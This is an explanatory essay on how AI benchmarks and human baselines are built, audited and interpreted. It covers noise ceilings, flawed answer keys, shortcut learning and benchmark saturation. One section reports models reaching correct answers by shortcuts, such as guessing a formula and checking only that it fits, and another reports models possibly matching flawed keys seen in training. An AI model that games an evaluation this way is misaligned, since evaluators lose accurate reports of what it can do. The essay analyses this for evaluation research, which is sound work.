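Researchers began arguing over the use of a single answer key soon after the entailment competitions started. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount that Zaenen and colleagues called in 2005 for a more precise definition of the task, including how much world knowledge readers should bring to it. A year later, Christopher Manning argued that the task should feel natural to untrained people, and that systems should model the inferences people make in practice. Later datasets mostly followed Manning's approach and gave light instructions, but they still reduced people's answers to one label per item.

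A single key gives an accuracy score that anyone can understand, and it requires fewer paid judgements. ChaosNLI's workers earned up to $0.50 for ten judgements, so 100 judgements cost as much as $5 per item, compared with 25 cents for five. The spread of answers also depends on who takes part. The case for a single key is stronger for factual questions. If 40% of people think that antibiotics kill viruses, a medical benchmark should not reward a model for giving that answer 40% of the time.

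A single answer key is hardest to justify when the right answer depends on how people read a text. It counts a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote, so a model loses points for a reading that nearly half of readers share. A single key can also hide disagreement that people need to know about. For example, a company that uses a model to check its contracts would want to know that readers disagree about a clause, even if one reading is slightly more popular.

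A single answer key is appropriate when evidence other than the annotators' judgments settles the answer, as in most of medicine and mathematics. If the task is to predict what readers infer, the spread of their answers is the better target, at least on items where a second group of annotators splits in the same way. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) extends this argument to training by recommending that models learn from the full spread of labels instead of the majority label.

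### Estimating the noise ceiling

To estimate a benchmark's noise ceiling, designers need to know how often its answer key is wrong. In the lease study, two more housing lawyers review the 33 disputed questions and find the key wrong on 15. Because experts can share the question writer's mistake, they also review a random 60 of the 267 questions on which most of the first lawyers matched the key. They find the key wrong on two.

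| Questions | Total | Reviewed | Wrong keys found | Estimated wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 33 | 33 | 15 | 15 |
| Undisputed | 267 | 60 | 2 | 9 |
| All | 300 | 93 | 17 | 24 |

The key is wrong on an estimated 24 of the 300 questions, or 8%, so the noise ceiling, the score a model would get by answering every question correctly, is about 92%. A model that scores 90% can therefore improve by only about two points, not ten. A model that scores 96% matched the key on 288 questions. Since the key is correct on only 276, the model must have matched at least 12 of its wrong answers.

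The estimate is rough because it relies on only two errors in a sample of 60. The Wilson interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 11%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 85% to 94%. Reviewing more undisputed questions would narrow that range.

Experts' scores are a much cheaper way to estimate the ceiling, but they can be very inaccurate. The first three lawyers averaged 84%, eight points below the estimated ceiling, because they sometimes made careless mistakes or lacked knowledge, as GPQA's expert validators did. Experts' scores can also overestimate the ceiling if the experts make the same error as the question writer and so agree with a wrong key.

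Some flawed questions still have a predictable answer. One GPQA question asks for the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, although these operators describe a process that changes a state. A validator pointed out the bad wording, and one of the formulas reportedly contained an error too. A physicist could still identify the right option because it met the mathematical conditions that any set of Kraus operators must satisfy.

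If *f* is the share of flawed questions and *m* is the chance that a perfect reader matches the key on one of them anyway, then

$$\text{noise ceiling}=1-f(1-m)$$

With *f* = 8%, the ceiling is 92% if a perfect reader never matches the flawed keys and 96% if the reader matches half of them. The second case would apply if each flawed question had two equally defensible answers.

Flawed questions matter less when scores are well below the ceiling. If a model improves from 40% to 60% on a benchmark whose answer key is wrong for 8% of questions, those questions can add at most 8 of the 20 points, so at least 12 must come from sound questions. Near the ceiling, higher scores increasingly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes.

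### What audits have found

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Its organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer, which raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. When they later rechecked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then reviewed the whole exam, using outside experts, repeated attempts by models and a final decision by their own experts. They judged 668 questions (27%) sound as released, repaired 1,143 (46%) and left 689 (28%) as uncertain. Some of the questions not judged sound only lacked a condition or had confusing notation, and many of the uncertain ones needed specialists whom the team didn't have, so these results don't show that 73% of the answers were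 wrong.

Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam. On items where the original question or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those items account for most of the overall gain, they make up very roughly a quarter of the exam. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the reviewers used models' answers as evidence when deciding what to correct.

The early estimate of FrontierMath's error rate was far too low, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives an original estimate of 7% faulty problems and uses 10% as a cautious figure. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems,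 according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The old estimate of the error rate had affected conclusions about what models could do. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time would solve at most 70% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, even with unlimited attempts. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to faulty problems and the other 20 to problems that were too hard for the models. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors alone could account for all 30 points.

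Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised every model's score and left the rankings broadly similar. An audit of four medical benchmarks in *From Small to Large* had a similar result. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, reviewed 612 questions, most of which the leading models had disagreed on or all twelve tested models had answered incorrectly. It initially flagged 136 questions and kept 125 of those flags after further review. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points, and the only change in the rankings was that two tied models were no longer tied.

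The medical audit also shows the limits of trusting a consensus among models. On 94 questions, no model chose the keyed answer and at least eight of the twelve chose the same other answer. The auditor upheld a complaint about the key on 59 of them, leaving 35 on which the models probably shared a mistake. The auditor is also a language model and may share some of their mistakes, so clinicians still need to review the flagged questions.

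Revising invalid questions can change rankings a lot when models' scores are close. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place among the models compared after those questions were revised.

There is less evidence for GPQA Diamond. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspicious response patterns and flagged six of 165 questions, or 3.6%. On these, weaker models seemed to guess, while stronger ones chose the same option, which the key marks as wrong. The key could be wrong, or the option could be a well-designed trap. Only specialists could tell which, so the paper counts the questions as sound.

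0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises a much harsher audit by an unnamed researcher, covering GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. The researcher blamed broken questions for a 92–93% ceiling on scores in tests such as GPQA Diamond. But Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on the original questions. Either fewer Diamond questions are broken than the researcher thought, or the model's answers match some of the flawed keys, perhaps because it saw them in training.

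### Dropping disputed questions

In the lease study, the designers would do better to correct the 15 wrong keys they found among the 33 disputed questions and keep the other 18, which are sound but difficult even for lawyers. Deleting all 33 would be the simplest response and would raise the lawyers' average from 84% to 91%, but it would discard those 18 and leave an estimated nine wrong keys among the other 267 questions.

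Deleting disputed items from a language task can remove much of what makes it difficult. The models that Nie and colleagues tested got about 90% of the items right where people agreed most and only about 50% where people agreed least. Without the disputed items, the models would have appeared to nearly solve the task. The benchmark would have kept simple inferences, such as from "on a beach" to "outdoors", and lost many items that depend on hints, vague words or assumptions about a speaker's intentions, which people have to deal with in ordinary conversation.

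Restricting GLUE to its unanimous items raised the average human score by 6.6 points. Discarding pairs without a consensus raises human scores on entailment datasets in the same way, so designers should report how many items they discarded and why.

Designers can also keep disputed items but score them separately. If a second group of people splits on an item in the same way as the first, designers can compare models' answers with the spread of human answers. If they can't tell whether an item is flawed, they can leave it out of the main score and publish it with a note. Zhai and colleagues did this for 689 uncertain questions, labeling each with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it.

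## What follows when a model scores above people?

Suppose a model scores 92% on a benchmark and people score 89%. Three different claims might follow, and they need different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model beat this group on these items | Both sides answered the same or comparable items under the same scoring rules, and the gap exceeds the margin of error |
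| The model is better at the task than people are | The people were suited to the task and had reason to do it well, the key is sound, the items are typical of the task, and the result holds on new ones |
| The model understands language as well as people do | The score comes from understanding and not from clues in the wording, and the tasks cover most of what people do with language |

A model could beat hurried crowd workers at reading leases and still do worse than housing lawyers. Even if it beat the lawyers too, it could still misread other kinds of text, such as a sarcastic email.

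### Models' leads on SuperGLUE

By 2023, people ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues asked whether such rankings justified calling models superhuman. They compared people with SuperGLUE's five best systems on ten tasks, including two diagnostic sets that don't count towards the overall score.

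| Task | People | Best of the five models | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 81.8 | 89.6 | 7.8 |
| ReCoRD | 91.7 | 96.4 | 4.7 |
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 92.4 | 3.4 |
| CommitmentBank | 95.8 | 98.6 | 2.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 96.0 | 2.4 |
| Gender diagnostic | 99.3 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 99.4 | −0.6 |
| Winograd schemas | 100.0 | 98.6 | −1.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.7 | −2.3 |
| General diagnostic | 76.6 | 72.9 | −3.7 |

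(For MultiRC, ReCoRD and CommitmentBank, these are F1 scores alone, so they differ from the two-metric averages given earlier.)

The best model led on six of the ten tasks, but some of these leads barely support even the claim that a model beat these people on this test. On BoolQ, people answered 100 of the 3,245 test questions, or 3%. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, nearly twice the model's lead. People answered only part of the test set on seven of the ten tasks. Tedeschi and colleagues list this partial testing among the factors that favour models, but a random sample is as likely to raise the human score as to lower it, so it makes the lead less certain without systematically inflating it.

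The model's lead over people on the gender diagnostic may not be real. The score is the share of sentence pairs on which a system gives the same answer when only a pronoun's gender changes, so a system that gives the same answer to every question scores 100. The only one of the five models to score 100 got −0.4 on the general diagnostic, where answers unrelated to the answer key score 0 on average. The next best model on the gender diagnostic scored 96.1, below people's 99.3.

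The two largest leads are on tasks with particularly weak human comparisons. ReCoRD's human score came from poorly paid crowd workers, and MultiRC's answer key is inconsistent. One MultiRC question asks how old an art collector was when he died. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as true but "81" and "80" as false, which no reader could work out from the text.

CommitmentBank's answer key follows a pattern that a trained model can pick up more easily than a person can. Tedeschi and colleagues found that the key usually marks a statement as following from the text if it appears there word for word, and as false if the text puts "I don't think" in front of it. A careful reader might object to the "false" label, because a statement can be true even if the speaker doesn't think so.

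Scoring methods and pay also varied from task to task. Tedeschi and colleagues add that benchmark papers often leave out the annotators' number, backgrounds and instructions, so readers can't judge whether their scores are a fair measure of human ability.

A claim about the task itself also needs evidence from new items. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a study in which BART, an older language model, answered factual questions from memory. Its accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. This is an extreme case, because a model cannot recall facts that were missing from its training data, but it shows how much a test can overstate ability when it overlaps with that data.

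SuperGLUE's leading systems had trained on examples of each task. In tests from early 2023, ChatGPT, which had no such training, scored 86.8 on BoolQ but only 58.0 on COPA, where people score 100.

Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman. They also acknowledged that without experiments under fair conditions, "we cannot even claim the opposite", that people were still better. Most of the flaws they found make the comparison unreliable, and only some clearly lowered the human scores, so their critique does not show that people were ahead, though it is sometimes read that way.

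### Right for the wrong reasons

A model can beat people on a sound test and still lack the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers can check for this with partial-input tests, which hide part of each item. They can also show the model the whole item but change it so that a giveaway word no longer points to the right answer.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) did this with a task closely related to textual entailment. Each item has a claim and a reason, and the test-taker chooses which of two assumptions connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

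BERT scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs, close to the 79.8% scored by people without training, while people with training scored 90.9%. But the word "not" helped predict the right answer. It appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items, and that assumption was correct in 61% of those items. BERT scored as high as 71% when given only the assumptions, without the claim or the reason.

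Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each assumption is now right in one version and wrong in the other, so the word "not" no longer helps a model pick the answer. Winograd schemas come in pairs for the same reason. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance. People who follow the argument should find the reversed items about as easy as the originals, but the paper reports no human score for them.

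McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested people as well as models. They suspected that entailment models had learned to answer "yes" whenever all the words of a statement also appeared in the text. This shortcut gives the right answer when the text is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the statement is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for the same statement when the text is "The actor was paid by the judge". MultiNLI's training data contained 2,158 items that supported this shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it.

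HANS is a set of 30,000 generated sentence pairs for which the shortcut always gives the answer "yes", but the right answer is "no" half the time. BERT, which had scored 84% on MultiNLI, was nearly always right on HANS when the answer was "yes" but scored far below the 50% chance level when it was "no". It got 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

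On a sample of HANS items, 95 crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about as accurate when the answer was "yes" (75%) as when it was "no" (77%), so they were probably not using the same shortcut as BERT.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, but its MultiNLI score only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. MultiNLI scores therefore couldn't distinguish a version of BERT that mostly identified who had paid whom correctly from one that didn't. Some of the improvement on HANS probably came from memorising sentence patterns, because BERT still failed on certain patterns that the researchers had held back from training.

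### Tests of newer models

Both experiments tested models from 2019 or earlier, which are far weaker than today's. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models still answered "yes" on 94.7% of HANS items, so ordinary training on entailment data can still teach the shortcut. These weren't frontier models, but a high HANS score from a frontier model would be hard to interpret, because the items have been public since 2019 and may be in its training data.

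*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do better on entailment items when the text and the statement shared more words. This overlap may explain the models' strong results on metaphors, but the finding is only a correlation, and items with a lot of shared wording may simply be easier.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edited logic questions without changing the right answers. The average accuracy of two fairly small models, Gemma 27B and Qwen 4B, barely moved, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A stable average can therefore hide unstable answers, although some models also answer differently when given exactly the same question twice.

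The clearest evidence about frontier models comes from science rather than language understanding. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) used a panel of models to judge whether correct answers to hard problems came with a valid derivation. The panel attributed between 8.2% and 44.1% of each tested model's correct answers to shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking only that it fits. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Kimi K3, at 48.1% to 46.9%, but without the flagged answers Kimi K3 was ahead, at 41.7% to 38.0%.

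These percentages are rough. The panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of 300 solutions. It flagged 61% of the solutions that the experts considered shortcuts, but the experts had accepted about a third of all the solutions it flagged.

What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. One problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, then tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaced the expected derivation. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer is right, and a mathematician with a computer might use the same method.

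### The risk of understating what models can do

Reports of models' failures can be as misleading as reports of their successes. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, checked ten papers analysing pretrained language models, chosen at random from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. On SuperGLUE's Winograd schemas, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader of 2021 research would therefore have seen the newest models' successes alongside the failures of much older ones.

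Bowman's main example is a 2017 experiment that inserted distracting material into SQuAD passages. The best model tested had F1 scores of 39 and 50 on two altered sets, compared with 81 on the original questions. By 2019 another model had scored 69 and 77 on the same altered sets, but researchers kept citing the 2017 results as if they described current systems.

Some papers still use results from older models to draw conclusions about language models in general. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that language models are still far behind people at general entailment, and the results it cites include ones for RoBERTa, from 2019, and Llama-2, from 2023. Those results are good evidence about these two models but very weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

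Scores on questions chosen because a model got them wrong are especially easy to misread. Bowman points out that one could build such a test against a careful person too. That person will sometimes disagree with the answer key on questions that have two defensible answers, and they would score 0% on a test made only of the questions where they disagreed.

Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. For HANS, this means reporting that BERT, trained on MultiNLI, failed in 2019 on items built to defeat models that rely on shared words.

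Bowman accepts that hype is a problem, and criticises a 2018 paper for claiming that machine translation had reached human parity. But understating what systems can do also causes problems. A company that sees a system working well is likely to distrust researchers who say that the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about its biases. Underestimating current systems also makes it harder to prepare for more capable ones.

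### When the comparison flatters people

A poor human baseline can make people look better than they are. Researchers may have tested only the most accurate workers, given people training that the models didn't get, or compared the vote of five people with one answer from a model. If nobody tested people, readers may assume that people would score close to 100%. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

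Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) show how far off that assumption can be in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They gave 117 people items from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral judgement. On average, people's answers matched the key only 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they matched it 45% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

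A model that scored 80% on these tests would look worse than people if we assumed that people score 100%, but it would score well above the people who took part. That wouldn't mean it was better at judging irony or support, because many of the answer keys are questionable. People also answered on sliding scales instead of choosing an option, which may have lowered their agreement with the key.

### Performance and competence

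Psychologists distinguish between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines as well. Either side can score above or below its competence:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high | Lucky guesses, outside help | Giveaway words, test questions in the training data |
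| Score too low | Haste, tiredness, unclear instructions | No examples, too little computation, an awkward answer format |

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers readily question a model's success but seldom scrutinize its failures as closely. They cite Lampinen's study of nested sentences, in which people's apparent lead over the models disappeared once the models got some examples, as people had.

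Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by checking which one it assigns a higher probability to. Models often score higher with the second method, because a model may assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences without being good at answering questions about grammar.

The distinction can become an excuse, since people can blame almost any failure on the test. Researchers can address this by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Firestone describes a project that taught sign language to a chimpanzee to see whether chimpanzees fail to speak only because of their vocal tracts. The chimpanzee learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really differ in linguistic ability.

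BERT failed on HANS largely because of its original training data. Other research had found that BERT could track the subjects of sentences, and extra training items fixed most of its mistakes. But BERT needed thousands of these items and still failed on some new patterns, which suggests that the data was not the only cause. The crowd workers' score of 76% probably understated their competence too, since even fluent readers can misread sentences like some of those in HANS. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people in an earlier experiment said that Jerry had played the violin.

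Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a method just because people don't use it. A program that stores a list of sums cannot add, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the list, but a program with a general method can, even if the method looks nothing like a person's. By this standard, BERT's word-overlap rule was a poor substitute for understanding because it failed when word order mattered. The search for six primes would work on other problems of the same kind.

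### What a claim about understanding needs

The claim that a model understands language as well as people do can mean at least two things. Ying and colleagues call a system human-level if it is as accurate as people, and human-like if it also resembles them in its mistakes and uncertainty. Scoring above the human baseline is evidence only that a model is human-level. For example, a model that never got the sentence about Jerry's violin wrong would be more accurate than people but less human-like.

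Under some definitions of understanding, no text benchmark can show whether a model understands language. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but notes that it doesn't predict how well such a system will do on tasks that use only text. Scores on those tasks therefore neither support nor refute the argument.

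If understanding means the ability to use language well in many situations, tests can provide evidence of it, but a single benchmark covers too few of those situations. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that leaderboards favour tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out much of how people use language. They also want systems to explain their answers. A good explanation is some evidence of understanding, but a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

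### Wording the result

The BoolQ scores support a narrow statement:

Google's ST-MoE-32B answered 92.4% of BoolQ's 3,245 test questions correctly. The majority vote of five crowd workers was correct on 89 of 100 randomly chosen test questions, but 100 questions are too few to show that the model was more accurate.

A claim about the task needs a better study. Suppose a model and a group of housing lawyers answer 1,000 new questions about leases, with a checked answer key and as much time as the lawyers want. If the model scores 93% and the lawyers average 84%, a fair report would be:

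> The model was more accurate than the average housing lawyer at answering multiple-choice questions about apartment leases.

Scoring above individual lawyers doesn't show that the model gives better legal advice, which also involves asking clients the right questions, or that it would beat several lawyers working together.

For language understanding in general, it is safer to describe the evidence than to announce that a model "understands". If the results justified it, researchers could write:

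> The model did at least as well as college-educated readers on new items from all twelve language tasks we tested, including versions rewritten to remove giveaway words.

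## Does a human baseline still show whether a benchmark can test frontier models?

A human baseline alone doesn't show whether a benchmark can test frontier models. A benchmark can test them if it can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. That depends on how far the models' scores are from the noise ceiling and how many questions the benchmark has, and human scores affect neither.

Suppose people score 70% on a test with a noise ceiling of 96%, and three models score 75%, 83% and 91%. All three models outscore people, but a reasonably long test will still rank them clearly. Now suppose people score 99% on another test, and three models score 97.8%, 98.0% and 98.1%. None of these models outscores people, but the test is saturated.

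On COPA, SuperGLUE's cause-and-effect task, people scored 100, so no model could ever score higher. By 2023 the best model scored 99.4, which left later models at most 0.6 points to gain.

A large gap between people and models doesn't guarantee a useful test either. In March 2026, people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while the most capable models scored below 1%. The models had plenty of room to improve, but with scores that low, it was hard to tell which model was best.

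A human score helps show how high a model could score. If people write their own answers and match the key on 93% of questions, roughly 93% or more of the questions have an answer that someone can find. A model that scores 55% therefore has about 38 points to gain. But once a model scores 94%, the human score can't show whether the 6% of questions the model misses are hard or broken.

### GPQA Diamond after models passed the experts

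GPQA Diamond stayed useful for more than a year after models outscored human experts. Experts recruited by OpenAI scored about 70% on its 198 questions, and o1 scored 78% in September 2024. Epoch AI later ran leading 2025 models on the same questions, and their scores ranged from 73.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 87.0% for Grok 4, with GPT-5 at 84.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8%.

All four models scored above the experts' 70%, but the test could still distinguish some of them. Grok 4 scored 13.8 points higher than Opus 4.1, with a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only 0.3 points apart, far too small a difference to rank them.

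Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, said on the organisation's podcast that GPQA was "only really saturated in winter of 2025", two years after its release. Scores have since risen further. Artificial Analysis lists 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, so it misses about seven of the 198 questions.

Suppose a new model gets six of those seven questions right and still gets all the others right. If the two models were equally good, all six differences would favour the same model only about 3% of the time, so the new model is probably better. With five differences, the figure is 6%, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually accept. A new model would therefore need a nearly perfect score to show that it is better, and some of the seven questions may have wrong answer keys.

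Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the tests behind the firm's overall ranking of models, now lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro under "Legacy Evaluations". Being on that list doesn't prove that a test is saturated, because the list also includes the full version of Humanity's Last Exam, which the firm replaced with a selection of 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard for a version of Humanity's Last Exam also called Diamond was only 60.6%.

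For MMLU, the estimated expert score of 89.8% happened to be a good guide to when the benchmark would saturate. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduced Humanity's Last Exam, gives MMLU as an example of a test on which scores above 90% limit what researchers can learn about the best models. But anyone who treated the human score as the point of saturation would have called GPQA Diamond saturated more than a year too early.

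Researchers can often recognise that a benchmark is saturated without a human baseline. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of programming tasks, Scale Labs lists the top three systems at 99.4%, 99.2% and 99.1%, each with a margin of error of about half a point. The differences are too small for the test to rank these three, however programmers would score. On a harder selection of the tasks, the leader scored 98.0% and the next two about 92%, so selecting harder tasks may have restored some separation between the top systems.

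### Nine people on SimpleBench

Some newer benchmarks use questions that should be easy for people. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about objects in space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. None of the questions needs more than high-school knowledge. Its human baseline is 83.7%, the average score of nine participants.

For a long time, SimpleBench's main point was that people beat every model. By November 2026, its site showed that claim crossed out, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in its subtitle. The crossed-out sentence listed Claude Fable as the best model, at 81.9%.

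An average of nine people is too uncertain to support a claim about a gap that small. If the scores of *N* people have a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% margin of error on their average is

$$t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For nine people, *t* is 2.31 instead of the usual 1.96, because nine scores give only a rough estimate of *s*, the spread in people's scores. Here is the margin for three plausible values of *s*, the smallest of which is the spread among SloPragEval's volunteers.

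| Standard deviation between people | Margin of error | Range for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | ±4.6 | 79% to 88% |
| 10 points | ±7.7 | 76% to 91% |
| 15 points | ±11.5 | 72% to 95% |

Claude Fable's 81.9% is well inside all three ranges, so SimpleBench's results were weak evidence that people in general were better than that model. A score of 85% would be equally weak evidence that a model was better than people. If the standard deviation is 10 points, SimpleBench would need to test about 120 people to reduce the margin of error to 1.8 points, the gap between Claude Fable and the human average. That margin still wouldn't account for bias in who took part, since people who volunteer for a test of trick questions may be unusually good at them.

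None of this shows whether SimpleBench is saturated. The human average of 83.7% is probably well below the highest achievable score, because people fall for trick questions. If nearly all the keyed answers are correct, models can exceed the human average and still have as much as 16 points to gain.

Epoch AI doubts that the remaining mistakes matter much in practice. Some models, for example, have advised people to walk to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned. Epoch AI compares such mistakes to human cognitive biases and suspects that models would usually catch them during a longer task. It still considers these tests useful for checking claims that AI is infallible.

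### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026 to test whether a model answers simple questions correctly every time. In one question, the model is shown a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 right answers.

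The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. Under the 16-answer rule, they passed an average of 85.8% of families, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they can evidently find the answers, but not every time.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single tries right. If its mistakes were scattered at random, it would pass only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of families. It passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families, where it seems to get very roughly three tries in ten wrong.

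DeepMind's strict rule also separates models better on the same questions. The top five are within about two points of each other on single tries, but 12 points apart when they have to be right every time. With 136 families, the margin of error on that difference is at most about 8 points.

People took the exam under a much easier rule, since a person needed one right answer and a model needed 16. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Because the rules differed, the scores of 90.8% and 85.8% don't show that people are more reliable than the models. On single tries, the leading models score higher than the raters did, although the models' scores also include the variants.

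People would score lower than 90.8% under the models' rule. If that average covers only the questions that DeepMind kept, three or four of the four raters answered each question correctly, and all four must have been right on about 63% of them. If we counted the four raters as four tries by one person, people would fail about 37% of families on the original question alone. This is too harsh, because one careful person might be right every time, while a group of four fails if any member makes a mistake.

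Asking one person the same question four times wouldn't work well either, because people remember their earlier answers. It would be fairer to give each person and each model one try at each of the four questions in a family, and count the family as passed only if all four answers are right.

The raters also helped screen out questions with wrong answer keys. Kelly and colleagues accepted an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Selecting questions this way lets in more wrong answer keys, but requiring three of four raters to match the key removes most of those questions.

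The strict scores matter even without a human comparison. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a small error rate adds up over a task with many steps. If a model is right 97% of the time on each step and its mistakes are independent, it will fail a 23-step task more often than it succeeds.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

About 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions. Another recent benchmark suggests that people are still much better than models at judging what they see.

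*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 questions about things that must be inferred from photographs and silent video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody stops running after a bus. Twenty people wrote answers under the same conditions as the models and got 93.1% right. The best model in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs, whose parent company helped build the test, has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%.

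Sampling error can't explain a gap of nearly 38 points. The human score is based on one answer to each of the 522 questions, which gives a margin of about 2 points, or perhaps 3 given that each person answered about 26 questions. Clues in the wording don't explain the models' scores either, since GPT-6 Astra got only 6.6% right without the pictures.

Guo and colleagues chose questions in a way that favoured people. Three reviewers in turn had to approve each question and its answer, and only 522 of 3,466 questions passed. Many of the others were subjective or could be answered by anyone who looked closely. The participants' 93.1% is therefore a score on scenes that people interpret in the same way, and people would agree less about a random street scene. The participants also came from a professional annotation company, so they may be more practised than most adults.

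Models' scores depend on the set-up here too. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.8% when it answered directly and 51.3% with software that let it inspect the images over many steps. The best result with such software was 59.3%, still far below people's scores.

Guo and colleagues argue that this ability "does not emerge simply from scaling test-time compute", that is, from letting a model reason for longer. Their results mostly support this but don't show that the gap will last. Newer models do much better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 30.5% and Opus 5.5 44.6%.

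The benchmark would separate these models regardless of how well people scored. The human baseline shows that people can answer most of the questions the models miss. Without it, a top score of 55% could equally mean that nearly half of the questions were too vague to answer.

### Epoch AI's case against the classic recipe

In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that the usual way of building reasoning benchmarks no longer works. These benchmarks have tasks that use only text, take people no more than several hours, are easy to mark, and are done better by human experts than by AI. Epoch AI advises giving up at least one of these four features.

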